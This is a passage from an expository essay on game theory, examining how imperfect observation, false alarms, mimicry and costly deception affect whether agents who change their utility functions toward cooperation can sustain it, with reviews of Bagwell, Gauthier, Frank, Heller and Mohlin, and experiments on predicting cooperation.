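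More generally, let T be the payoff from betraying a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. The threshold is (T − R) / (T − P), the gain from a successful betrayal divided by what the betrayer loses if the partner defects too. If the payoff from betrayal were 10 instead of 6, Rose would have to recognise five unchanged agents out of nine. If it were 5.5, one in nine would be enough.

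The formula leaves out the victim's payoff of 0 because it assumes that Bill's partner has changed. If some partners have not, a changed Bill will sometimes fail to recognise one and get 0 instead of 1. Changing then pays only if the share of changed agents in the population is at least (1 − p) / 4p. The minimum share is one quarter when p is one half and three quarters when p is one quarter. When p is one fifth, everybody else must already have changed. The changed agents must also be willing to trust a stranger about whom they have noticed nothing wrong. If p is one half and betrayal is worth 4 to them, they are willing only if they make up at least a third of the population. So a detection rate of one fifth can sustain cooperation among agents who have all changed, but starting cooperation requires a higher rate.

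Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use a related idea to explain why people in experiments often cooperate when defecting would pay them more. Their players keep the same preferences, but each believes that if it decides to defect, the other may detect this in time and defect as well. In the running example, a player who is sure of facing a would-be cooperator should cooperate if the chance of detection is at least one fifth, the same figure as before. If the player is only half sure, the chance must be at least two fifths.

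### False alarms

Now suppose Rose sometimes suspects Bill even though he has changed. She sees a bad sign in 80 per cent of unchanged agents and 10 per cent of changed ones. Bill sees signs about her with the same accuracy, and neither knows what the other has seen.

If all changed agents defect when they see a bad sign and cooperate otherwise, a changed agent among other changed agents averages 4.6 by its original utility function, while an unchanged agent among them averages only 2. Judging by these averages alone, Bill seems to have good reason to change.

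If everybody has changed and Rose knows it, she has no good reason to act on a bad sign about Bill, because it must be a false alarm. He will cooperate unless he has had a false alarm about her, so the chance that he cooperates is at least 90 per cent. A changed Rose needs that chance to be only 50 per cent to cooperate herself, so she ignores the sign. But if she ignores bad signs, Bill can keep his original utility function and get 6, just as he could when she saw nothing.

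So universal change followed by cooperation is not an equilibrium here. The same reasoning applies even if Rose has only one false alarm in a million. It doesn't apply if she has none, because a bad sign then proves that Bill has not changed, even if she never expected to see one.

Kyle Bagwell discovered this problem in a more general setting. Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) kept the first assumption but dropped the second, and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

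Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example by computer. A leader chooses S or C, and a follower then chooses S or C as well. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more from C whatever the follower does, so if they move together, both play C and the leader gets 4. A follower who sees the leader's move does best to match it, so the leader can play S and get 5. This changes if the follower sees the wrong move even 1 per cent of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader has played S will treat any contrary signal as an error and play S regardless, so the leader will switch to C and get 6. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one in which both play C.

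### What randomising restores

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. When the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the equilibrium with perfect observation. In the example with 1 per cent noise, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. The follower plays S after seeing S, and after seeing C still plays S about 49 per cent of the time. Because the leader sometimes plays C, the follower has a reason to respond to the signal. Turocy shows that an equilibrium with a high chance of commitment exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

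With detection at 80 per cent and false alarms at 10 per cent, Bill and Rose can reach a similar equilibrium, in which about 89.5 per cent of agents change. The changed agents cooperate when they see no bad sign, and still cooperate about 70 per cent of the time when they do see one.

A changed agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner has a bad sign. Changed agents with a bad sign make up 8.95 per cent of all partners (a tenth of 89.5), and unchanged agents with a bad sign make up 8.4 per cent (four fifths of 10.5), so a partner with a bad sign is a changed agent slightly more than half the time. Since changed agents cooperate with each other about 97 per cent of the time, the chance that this partner will cooperate is one half, which is exactly the chance that makes a changed agent indifferent.

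Agents must also be indifferent between changing and not changing. Changed partners cooperate with an unchanged agent about 76 per cent of the time, so an unchanged agent earns about 1 + 5 × 0.76 × 0.895, or 4.4. A changed agent also earns about 4.4, after losses from false alarms and unchanged partners. This is less than the 5 from full cooperation but far more than the 1 from mutual defection.

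The balance also tends to correct itself. If more than about 91 per cent of agents had changed, bad signs would be false so often that changed agents would ignore them all, and unchanged agents would earn 1 more than changed ones. If fewer than about 89 per cent had changed, changed agents would act on every bad sign, and unchanged agents would earn far less than changed ones. This assumes that changed agents keep cooperating when they see nothing wrong. If they all came to expect defection, everybody would get 1, as in every version of the game so far.

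As observation improves, the population comes closer to full cooperation. With detection at 99 per cent and false alarms at 1 per cent, 99 per cent of agents change and each earns about 4.94. Changed agents still cooperate despite nearly four fifths of the bad signs they see, because defecting against about one unchanged agent in five is enough to remove the gain from staying unchanged. The detection threshold of one fifth applies here too, but to the chance that Rose both sees the sign and acts on it.

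If Rose moves first and only she needs to know about Bill, the same error rates give a worse result. She will cooperate if there is at least a one in five chance that Bill has changed, so she often trusts him despite bad evidence. In the mixed equilibrium, Bill changes only two thirds of the time, and when Rose sees a bad sign, she still cooperates about 72 per cent of the time. Bill averages about 4.9, but Rose averages less than she would if his change were certain, because an unchanged Bill betrays her whenever she cooperates.

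Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to several leaders and followers. They found that a particular equilibrium of the game with perfect observation may not survive even the slightest noise. In almost all games, however, at least one outcome that rational players could reach with perfect observation remains approximately reachable with small noise, and the exceptions require special coincidences among the payoffs. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that even a small cost of observation eliminates the value of commitment entirely, whereas Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that this value survives in full when the second mover can buy a more or less precise signal.

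Another solution depends on Bill knowing what Rose has seen. Bagwell's result requires the follower to have a single best response to each of the leader's actions, a condition that *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) states in a footnote. Two changed agents don't meet this condition, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria between them. Suppose that Bill and Rose can both see every sign, and that both expect defection after a bad one. Rose then defects when she sees a bad sign about Bill, even if she is sure it is false, because she expects him to defect as well. With the error rates above, two changed agents average 4.24 each. An unchanged Bill facing a changed Rose would average only 1.9, so he has a strong reason to change, and nobody has to randomise. The drawback is that two changed agents still both defect, and get 1 each, in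 19 per cent of their meetings.

These difficulties come from errors in what players observe, and imprecise but correct observation need not cause them. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (2014), a working paper from the research network CESifo, studies players who choose rules for responding to each other's rules. Each player sees only which broad class the other's rule belongs to, but never gets the class wrong. In any two-player game with finitely many actions, this is enough for equilibria with payoffs arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it can guarantee itself. In the running example, these include 5, 5. So Rose may not need to know exactly how much Bill dislikes betrayal if she can reliably tell whether his dislike exceeds some threshold.

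### How people respond to noisy commitments

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's argument on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. A first mover could commit to an action that would benefit them only if the second mover went along. If the first mover committed and the second went along, they earned 4.80 and 2.40 German marks respectively. If neither did, they earned 3.20 and 4.80. For any given choice by the second mover, the first mover earned 1.60 more by not committing, so committing could help only by changing the second mover's choice.

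In each of three versions of the game, 20 pairs played five rounds, and players changed partners every round. Second movers always learned the first mover's true choice in one version, but the information had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong in another and a 10 per cent chance in the third. The players drew numbered chips from an urn to produce the errors.

With no errors, first movers committed 77 per cent of the time. With 1 per cent errors, they committed 83 per cent of the time, and by the last round 19 out of 20 did so. Huck and Müller suspect that players in the version without errors got bored and tried something else. With 10 per cent errors, only 7 out of 20 committed in the first round, which roughly fits Bagwell's argument, but the number rose to 14 by the fifth round. In a further session with the same error rate, 11 pairs played ten rounds, and the number of first movers who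 committed rose from 3 to 9.

The second movers' behaviour explains this pattern. When the signal indicated a commitment, they went along with it more than 92 per cent of the time in the games with errors. When it indicated no commitment, they ignored it in 14 of 102 cases, according to the round-by-round figures. In the mixed equilibrium favoured by van Damme and Hurkens, they would have ignored it about half the time with 1 per cent errors and three eighths of the time with 10 per cent errors. Second movers as a group therefore ignored signals of no commitment less often than the mixed equilibrium requires, which made committing even more worthwhile.

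Huck and Müller conclude that experienced first movers do not lose their commitment power, and that last-round behaviour is consistent with the mixed equilibrium, although they had few observations of how second movers respond to bad signals. The experiment is good evidence that slight noise need not ruin a commitment in practice. It is weaker evidence about changed utility functions, because the signal concerned an action, the errors were random draws from an urn, and first movers could not make themselves look more committed than they were.

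### Gauthier's translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier also argued that real people can judge each other's dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. He called such people "translucent", as opposed to transparent or opaque. He used the name "constrained maximisers" for agents disposed to cooperate with the similarly disposed, the disposition Macintosh objected to, and "straightforward maximisers" for agents who always take the larger payoff available. In his account too, whether the cooperative disposition pays depends on a threshold for how reliably agents detect each other's dispositions.

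Let s be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let e be the probability that a straightforward maximiser manages to exploit a constrained one, and let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. In all other meetings, both agents defect and get 1. In the running example, a constrained maximiser then earns 1 + 4rs − (1 − r)e on average, and a straightforward one earns 1 + 5re. Being constrained pays better when

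s / e > 1 + 1 / (4r).

If nearly everybody is constrained, successful recognition has to be only a little more than 1.25 times as likely as exploitation. The ratio must exceed 1.5 if half the population is constrained, 3.5 if a tenth is, and 26 if one in a hundred is, so a small minority of constrained maximisers would need very good judgement. Gauthier's own example uses less favourable payoffs, with mutual defection worth a third as much as successful betrayal and mutual cooperation worth two thirds. The ratio must then exceed 3 when half the population is constrained.

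Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, points out that the argument should allow for accidental exploitation, and that the two probabilities cannot vary freely. Accidental exploitation occurs when one constrained maximiser cooperates and the other misjudges it and defects. With the error rates used above and agents who act on every sign, this happens in 18 per cent of meetings between constrained maximisers. The two probabilities are linked because they depend on the same judgement. For instance, agents who trust everyone never fail to cooperate with each other, but everyone can exploit them, so s and e are both 1 and the condition fails.

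With the same error rates, s is 0.81 and e is 0.2, a ratio of about 4. This easily meets Gauthier's condition when half the population is constrained. It also meets the condition when nearly everybody is constrained, which is where cooperation broke down in the analysis of false alarms. The results differ because Gauthier's constrained maximisers act on a bad sign even when they have strong reason to think it false. Franssen's main objection is to this kind of assumption. In his view, Gauthier's argument may apply to one rational actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules, but it does not show that constrained maximisation is rational when everyone else is also choosing rationally.

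Whether this objection succeeds depends on the other agents. If they have fixed habits of suspicion, Gauthier's condition correctly describes when an agent does better by joining them. The second movers in Berlin behaved somewhat like this, since they acted on most of the bad signals they received. If the others reconsider each sign given how common unchanged agents are, imperfect recognition can at best produce the mixed equilibrium, unless they can all see the signs.

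### When any utility function can appear

So far Bill has had only two utility functions to choose from, one that values betraying a cooperator at 6 and one that values it at 4. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya removed this restriction in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They modeled how preferences evolve in a large population whose members meet at random to play a game and may rank its outcomes in any way. Each player sees the partner's preferences with probability p and otherwise knows only how common each kind of preference is. What players see is always correct, and neither knows whether the other has seen anything.

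*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018), which builds on this model, describes its test of stability. After a few newcomers with a different preference arrive, the existing members must do well enough to survive, and everyone must keep behaving almost as before.

If p is 1, so that all preferences are visible, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if everyone used it. An inefficient outcome can be upset by what the economist Arthur Robson called a secret handshake. Suppose everyone defects and earns 1. A few newcomers with Panchekha's changed utility function can defect against the existing members, which also earns them 1, and cooperate with each other, which earns them 5. They earn more on average, so their preference spreads.

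If p is 0, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, as Ely and Yilankaya had already found. Every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing its action, is stable.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also showed that stable outcomes in which players don't randomise must still be efficient when p is close to 1, and must still be Nash equilibria when p is close to 0. But an inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable when p is 0 may become unstable when p is even slightly higher.

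They illustrate this with a coordination game. The game between two changed agents, in which each does best by matching the other, also works as an example if its numbers are treated as material payoffs, so that defecting against a cooperator really yields only 4. Suppose everybody defects and p is 0.1. Newcomers then arrive who cooperate only when they recognise another newcomer. When two of them meet, both recognise the other 1 per cent of the time and get 5 each. Only one does so 18 per cent of the time, and they average 2. The rest of the time both defect and get 1. The newcomers therefore average 1.22 when they meet each other, while the existing members always get 1.

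Misunderstandings between newcomers are far more common here than successful handshakes, but even the misunderstandings help them on average, because a newcomer who cooperates alone loses 1 while the partner gains 3. The newcomers do need an extreme preference, because they must be willing to cooperate when the partner has only a 10 per cent chance of cooperating. In the running example's terms, they must value betraying a cooperator at less than −4.

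The same newcomers can also invade a population of defectors in the running example, where they would average 1.4 with each other, so universal defection is unstable there at every p above 0. Tu and Juang, who study players drawn from separate populations such as buyers and sellers, also give a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable whenever there is any chance of observation.

Cooperation is not stable either, so it need not take over as soon as agents can see a little of each other's preferences. Suppose everyone has Panchekha's changed utility function and can see everyone else's preferences perfectly. A newcomer arrives who doesn't care whether it cooperates or defects, and who happens to cooperate exactly half the time. A changed agent facing this newcomer is indifferent, so cooperating is one of its best responses. If it cooperates, the newcomer averages 5.5 in material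 terms, while the changed agents get only 5 with each other.

The changed agents see perfectly well what they are dealing with. They are open to exploitation because they are willing to cooperate with a partner who might defect. The more they dislike betraying a cooperator, the more defection they will put up with:

| Value placed on betraying a cooperator | Chance of cooperation needed from the partner | Most that a part-time defector can earn |
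|---|---|---|
| **0** | 17% | 5.83 |
| **3** | 33% | 5.67 |
| **4** | 50% | 5.50 |
| **4.9** | 91% | 5.09 |
| **5** | 100% | 5.00 |

Only the agent in the last row is safe. It values betraying a cooperator at exactly 5, the same as mutual cooperation, so it is willing to cooperate only with a partner who is certain to cooperate. If it valued betrayal any more highly, it would never cooperate. When preferences are fully visible, 5 is the only value that makes cooperation stable in the running example. Choosing this value conflicts with the earlier advice to lower the value well below what equilibrium requires.

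The safe value stops sustaining cooperation as soon as p falls below 1. Suppose 1 per cent of the population are newcomers who always defect. An agent with the safe value who cannot see its partner's preferences expects 4.95 from cooperating, which is 99 per cent of 5, and 4.96 from defecting, because it also gets 1 from each defector it meets. So it defects. An agent who sees that its partner has the safe value must still allow for the chance that the partner cannot see its preferences and will defect, so it defects too, and all cooperation ends.

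This is why the threshold of one fifth disappears once every utility function is possible. That detection rate made only one alternative, keeping the original 6, unprofitable. A part-time defector doesn't need to escape detection, so raising p doesn't stop it unless p reaches 1, which requires certainty about every partner. In the running example, universal cooperation is unstable at every p below 1 and universal defection is unstable at every p above 0, so for any p in between, the population must either keep changing or settle into some mixture of behaviour.

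That is a much stricter standard than most agents would have to meet. The part-time defector succeeds only if changed agents, who are indifferent about how to treat it, happen to cooperate. A population that customarily refused to cooperate with such partners would be hard to exploit this way. The model also restricts agents to preferences over the outcomes of the game. Macintosh's preferences, which depend on what kind of agent the partner is, could rule out cooperating with a part-time defector. For Bill and Rose, who choose between two given utility functions, one fifth remains the right threshold as long as there are no false alarms. The evolutionary results are mainly a reason not to expect a whole population to stay at that point while new preferences keep appearing.

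These results also depend on observation being rare but perfectly accurate. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, a player with a p of 0.01 sees the partner's exact preferences one time in 100 and otherwise sees nothing. Pardo's *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (2017) considers signals that can be wrong. It shows that when a signal carries almost no information about the partner's preferences, all strict equilibria are stable, however often players receive it. Mutual defection therefore remains stable under frequent but nearly uninformative signals, even though rare, accurate ones can upset it.

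False alarms can keep a population defecting even when the signal is fairly good. Suppose newcomers to a population of defectors cooperate with anyone who shows a certain sign, which 80 per cent of newcomers and 10 per cent of existing members show. Newcomers average 4.2 with each other but only 0.9 with existing members, because they sometimes cooperate with them by mistake. Existing members average 1 with each other and 1.5 with newcomers. The newcomers do better than existing members only once they make up more than about 3.6 per cent of the population. Below that share, they lose more to defectors who happen to show the sign than they gain from meeting each other.

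## Displays that are hard to fake

In the examples so far, Rose has seen signs about Bill with given error rates, but we haven't explained where the signs come from or why an unchanged Bill doesn't simply produce the good ones. Robert Frank's answer is that feelings show. A blush may reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but Frank (1987) points out that being known to blush is a great advantage in situations that require trust. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, he argues that a self-interested person might well want a conscience, provided that other people can see it. Harrington (1989) commented on the model, and Frank (1989) replied.

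### A conscience that shows

Frank starts with Schelling's story of a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to free his hostage. The hostage gladly promises not to go to the police, but both know that the hostage will have no reason to keep the promise once free, so the kidnapper reluctantly kills the hostage. Schelling's solution is for the hostage to confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who can then use it as blackmail. In Frank's alternative, the hostage would feel too guilty to break the promise, and the kidnapper can recognise this.

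Anyone can claim to have a conscience, so Frank relies instead on signs that accompany feelings and people do not fully control, such as tone of voice, posture, facial expression and eye movements. These signs need not be perfect. Frank uses his model to examine whether honest people can survive when the signs are only statistically reliable.

*道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野 2021), a Japanese review of Frank's paper, explains the model. Honest people never cheat a partner, even when nobody could punish them, and dishonest people always cheat. Each person gives off a visible signal equal to the average for their type plus a random disturbance. The average is higher for honest people, but the two types' ranges overlap. Any two people can enter a full joint venture, which is a prisoner's dilemma, or a limited one in which each can watch the other. The limited venture has the same payoff as mutual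 defection in the full one.

In the running example, an honest person's expected payoff from a full venture is 5 times the probability that the partner is honest, while a limited venture pays 1. The full venture is therefore better if that probability is above one fifth. As honest people become more common, a partner with a given signal is more likely to be honest, so people accept lower signals.

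Everybody wants a partner with a high signal, so the two people with the highest signals pair up first, then the next two, and so on. Partners end up with similar signals, which makes a high signal valuable to anyone who has it, and especially to a mimic (an agent that shows the signs of a changed utility function but keeps its original one).

A simplified version with three kinds of signal shows why neither honest nor dishonest people take over. Suppose 30 per cent of honest people give a sign that no dishonest person can give, and 10 per cent of dishonest people give a sign that no honest person gives. Everyone else looks alike and pairs up at random within that group.

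When honest people are rare, most of the people who look alike are dishonest, so nobody trusts them. Honest people with the clear sign find each other and get 5, and everyone else gets 1. When almost everybody is honest, those who look alike trust each other, and nine out of ten dishonest people can betray a trusting partner for 6. The average payoffs are:

| Share of honest people | Honest person's average | Dishonest person's average |
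|---|---|---|
| **Close to 0%** | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| **40%** | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| **56%** | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| **80%** | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| **Close to 100%** | 5.00 | 5.50 |

If the more successful type spreads, the population settles at about 56 per cent honest. Everybody then earns much more than in a population of defectors, but dishonest people earn as much as honest ones.

The outcome depends on how many people of each type give a sign that the other type never gives. When nearly everybody is honest, a dishonest person who is exposed with probability b earns 6 − 5b on average. Universal honesty is therefore stable only if b is at least one fifth, the same as the detection threshold in the previous section.

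The sign that only honest people can give matters when honesty is rare. Suppose dishonest people could sometimes give it too, and it was only eight times as common among the honest. While fewer than one person in 33 was honest, more than four out of five people with the sign would be dishonest. Nobody would trust anyone, and honest people would earn the same 1 as everyone else. So honesty can spread from a very small start only if dishonest people can hardly ever give at least some of the signs.

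Carmichael (2010), in *Cheaters never prosper, sometimes*, observes that a small increase in the number of cheaters soon reverses itself in Frank's model. However, many other attractive evolutionary models have no small, stable share of cheaters. Frank's mixture of honest people and cheaters is therefore more useful as evidence that honesty can survive without perfect signals than as a prediction of how many cheaters a society will contain.

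### What checking costs

So far, players have been able to read a partner's signs without giving up any payoff. Suppose now that Rose moves first and can give up 0.25 units of payoff to find out for certain whether Bill has changed. Let h be the share of changed agents in the population. If she trusts him without checking, she gets 5h on average. If she checks, she gets 5 by cooperating with a changed partner and 1 by defecting against an unchanged one, so she averages 5h + (1 − h) − 0.25.

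Checking is better than trusting blindly only if fewer than 75 per cent of agents have changed (1 − h > 0.25). Rose can also get 1 by defecting without checking. If fewer than 6.25 per cent have changed, she is too unlikely to find a changed partner to make checking worthwhile.

When nearly everyone is honest, first movers therefore have no reason to check, so mimics can return. If a share c of first movers check and the rest trust everyone, an unchanged Bill averages 6 − 5c, while a changed Bill gets 5. The unchanged Bill does better when fewer than one in five first movers check. Changed agents then become less common until checking is worthwhile again.

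*Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) models this process. People differ in whether they are trustworthy and whether they can detect trustworthiness in others, and both traits spread according to the payoffs they bring. As in the example, being able to detect trustworthiness is worthwhile only when the share of trustworthy people is in a middle range. People bear the cost of this ability even when they move second and have no use for it, so a cost of 0.25 counts double and the limits of that range become 12.5 and 50 per cent.

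Güth and colleagues find that, under some conditions, both kinds of trait can coexist at a single balance point, but the population circles around that point without settling there. In earlier studies, where players could decide strategically whether to buy information, the population did settle. If detection is an ability that people inherit or learn slowly, we should therefore expect periods of widespread trust followed by periods of widespread cheating.

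Frank also adds a cost of checking to his model. Checking is more valuable there because it helps honest people find each other, as well as protecting them from a partner they have already met. An honest person with a clear sign can pay 0.25 to find a similar partner, which leaves a payoff of 4.75. Pairing at random and trusting everyone yields 5h, where h is the share of people who are honest, so such a person stops checking only when that share exceeds 95 per cent. Mimics can still return, but honesty has to be more widespread first.

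In the example that 鵜野 works through, the stable share of honest people is higher when people have to pay to check signals than when checking is free. People who have to pay demand better signals before entering a full venture. This hurts dishonest people more, because their signals are lower on average.

### Secret handshakes and false beards

Frank illustrates mimicry with butterflies. The monarch is poisonous, and predators learn to avoid its wing pattern. The viceroy has a similar pattern and, in the traditional account, gets the protection without the poison. (Biologists later found that viceroys taste bad too.) Frank infers from such cases that originals and mimics can coexist if perfect imitation is impossible and close inspection takes a lot of effort. But this doesn't explain why imitation would remain imperfect, since any mimic with a slightly better copy would do better than the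 rest.

The same difficulty affects the secret handshake, by which a few newcomers to a population of defectors recognise and cooperate with each other. In Robson's original 1990 version, the newcomers use a signal that the existing members don't notice or can't profit from noticing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent can learn the handshake and defect anyway. This mimic gets 6 from a newcomer who cooperates, 1 from another mimic and 1 from an existing member. A newcomer gets 5 from another newcomer, 0 from a mimic and 1 from an existing member. The mimic's lead equals the share of the population that gives the signal, so it grows as the handshake spreads. Eventually everybody gives the signal and defects. A new handshake can then restart the process, but only if some signal is still unused.

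Biologists know this as the green-beard problem. In 1964, William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, lets them recognise the mark in others and makes them help those who have it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the example of such a mark. Carriers of a mutation that keeps the beard but removes the helpfulness would receive help without giving it, so the mutation should spread. Andy Gardner and Stuart West argued in 2009 that Frank's model has the same weakness, because it assumes that honesty and an honest appearance are inherited together. If dishonest people could have the same distribution of signals as honest people, honesty would disappear.

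One possible defence is that the same emotion produces both the behaviour and the display. If sympathy makes Bill cooperate and also softens his expression, a mutation that removes the sympathy also removes the expression. The display is then an index, a sign physically tied to what it indicates. This answers the objection if behaviour and display cannot be separated. But Bill might sincerely feel sympathy while talking to Rose and feel much less half an hour later, when he decides alone whether to betray her. And if some people can call up the expression without the feeling, natural selection or practice will favour them.

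Mimicry also led Robson and Samuelson to call, in 2011, for models in which signals of preferences evolve too. Economists often say that people can observe each other's preferences through signals such as a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes. But evolution also shapes these signals and how closely they follow the emotions behind them. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", they wrote, in a passage quoted by Heller and Mohlin (2019) in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*.

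### When deception has a price

Heller and Mohlin's model is closer to the kind that Robson and Samuelson wanted, because it lets the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. Each person has a level of sophistication and a utility function, which may rank the outcomes of the game in any way. Every level of sophistication above the lowest requires resources. These may be energy, since brain tissue uses a lot of it, or time spent learning to deceive instead of something else.

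People meet at random. If one is more sophisticated, that person deceives the other with some probability. The deceiver then sees what the victim wants and can make the victim expect any action. The victim does whatever is best given that false expectation. If the deception fails, or if both are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium of the game those preferences create.

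The main condition for stable cooperation compares two numbers. The gain from betrayal, g, is what an agent gets by defecting when everybody else cooperates, minus what it gets by cooperating. The effective cost of deception, c, is the cost of a level of sophistication divided by the probability that somebody at that level deceives somebody at the lowest level. If there are several higher levels, c is the smallest of these ratios:

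c = min (cost of the level / probability of successful deception).

Cooperation is stable if and only if g ≤ c, where "stable" means that no small group of newcomers can do better than the existing members. The theorem requires that no other outcome has a higher total payoff than mutual cooperation, and that some action always keeps the partner's payoff below the cooperative one. The running example meets both conditions, since mutual cooperation has the highest total, 10, and defecting limits the partner to 1.

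The gain from betrayal in the running example is 6 − 5 = 1. Suppose the only deception skill available lowers its user's payoff by 0.5 and works 40 per cent of the time. Deceivers then give up an average of 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 for each successful betrayal, which is more than the gain of 1, so cooperation is stable. A deceiver gets 6 when the skill works and 5 when it doesn't, minus 0.5 either way. The average is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 − 0.5 = 4.9, which is less than the 5 that ordinary cooperators get.

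If the skill works 80 per cent of the time, the effective cost falls to 0.625 and a deceiver averages 5.3, so deceivers can invade. The break-even success rate is 50 per cent. Whether deceivers can invade also depends on the stakes. If betraying a cooperator yielded 7 instead of 6, the gain would be 2, and even the skill that works 40 per cent of the time would be worth acquiring.

When cooperation is stable in this model, everybody has the lowest level of sophistication. Deception would require a sacrifice, and this protects cooperation even though nobody makes the sacrifice. A population without skilled liars might therefore be one in which deception requires a large sacrifice, rather than one in which people are naturally honest. If that sacrifice became smaller, the absence of liars in the past would be no reason to expect their absence in the future.

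When the effective cost is below 1, the running example has no stable state. Deceivers can invade a population of cooperators, and a version of the secret handshake upsets a population of defectors. Heller and Mohlin show that, unless the payoffs coincide in special ways, any stable population must play efficiently in every meeting. The population therefore keeps changing, as it does when a handshake is easy to mimic.

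The result depends on how powerful deceivers are in the model. They know whether a deception has worked before they choose an action, so after a failure they can cooperate and still get 5. If they instead had to commit to defecting in advance, and got only 1 when the deception failed, the skill that works 80 per cent of the time would yield 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.5 = 4.5. This is less than 5, so cooperation would be stable. Heller and Mohlin expect stable states to remain stable if deception is less powerful than they assume, but leave this for later research.

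A more doubtful assumption is that people see each other's preferences perfectly whenever nobody is deceiving anybody. In the running example, the cooperators in the stability proof are the agents from the previous section, who value betraying a cooperator at exactly 5 and stop cooperating as soon as observation is less than certain. Heller and Mohlin stress how much depends on what people observe when there is no deception. Their condition shows how much deceivers must lose by deceiving when honest people can read each other easily, and ordinary misreading is a separate problem.

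### Can people recognise a cooperator?

Experiments on whether people can predict each other's choices usually compare their accuracy with chance, but sustaining cooperation requires more than better-than-chance accuracy. In the running example, cooperating always lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and a partner's cooperation always raises it by 5. Changing its utility function to favor cooperation therefore benefits the agent only if the change makes the partner at least 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate.

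The best-known evidence in Frank's favour comes from an experiment he published with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Groups of three people talked for half an hour and then went to separate rooms. Each person played one prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices. People cooperated about 74 per cent of the time. Those expected to cooperate did so 81 per cent of the time, while those expected to defect did so 57 per cent of the time, more than twice the overall defection rate.

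These figures imply that partners identified only about 40 per cent of defections, and wrongly expected defection in about 11 per cent of cases where the person cooperated. If people cooperated exactly when they expected cooperation, they would cooperate with 89 per cent of cooperators and 60 per cent of defectors. This 29-point difference is enough for the running example. With these error rates, about 81 per cent of agents would change in the mixed equilibrium of the previous section, and each agent would earn about 3.9.

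The same accuracy would not be enough in every dilemma. Suppose a lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperators 2, mutual defectors 1 and the victim 0. Cooperating still lowers a player's payoff by 1, but a partner's cooperation raises it by only 2, so the difference would have to be 50 percentage points. It is also unclear what the players were detecting. Three people who got on well might all have become more willing to cooperate and more likely to expect it. Their predictions would then be accurate even if they had detected nothing about anyone's lasting character.

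In 2016, Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay used this design again. They again found that people who met face to face, with the game announced beforehand, could predict their partner's choice better than chance.

People predict cooperation less accurately when they only watch. Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven (2012) showed people contestants from a television programme that ended in a prisoner's dilemma for real money. The observers estimated how likely each contestant was to cooperate, before and after the contestants talked to each other. Their estimates averaged only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who defected. If trust followed these estimates, a cooperator in the running example would gain 0.35 from extra trust and give up 1 by cooperating.

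The observers correctly expected more cooperation from women and from contestants who volunteered a promise. But a person's sex doesn't show that they have changed their utility function, and anyone can make a promise once people know that promises work. So part of the observers' accuracy has little to do with involuntary displays of feeling.

Studies of conversations and short video clips have had mixed results. Joseph Manson and colleagues (2013) found that neither conversation partners nor outside observers could pick out defectors better than chance. Sonja Vogt and colleagues (2013) likewise found that short clips did not help people judge who was trustworthy. However, Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues (2012) reported that players could use facial expressions to signal credibly that they intended to cooperate.

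In the two studies with negative results, the players talked before learning about the game or were told not to discuss it, whereas in the study by Reed and colleagues they knew what they were going to play. Perhaps the results differed because people reveal an intention only after they have formed one. If so, such signals would help Rose when she questioned Bill about a particular deal. They would be less helpful for finding out whether he had permanently changed his utility function, because a lasting change should be visible whether or not he knew which game was coming.

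Smiles influence trust even when they carry no information. Patrick Mussel and colleagues (2014) randomly paired photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces with offers to divide a sum of money, and people were more willing to accept an unfair offer if it came with a smile. The fact that smiling people receive more cooperation is therefore not evidence that they deserve it. Lucy Johnston and colleagues (2010), for instance, found that people cooperated more with those who showed smiles of real enjoyment than with those who showed other smiles, a reaction that a mimic would want to exploit.

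Still photographs seem to be of little use. Bastian Jaeger and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, with 131 and 266 students, in which people could earn money by judging correctly from a face whether a stranger was trustworthy. Neither their decisions to trust nor their explicit predictions were related to how the strangers had behaved. Showing only the face, without hair or clothing, did not help.

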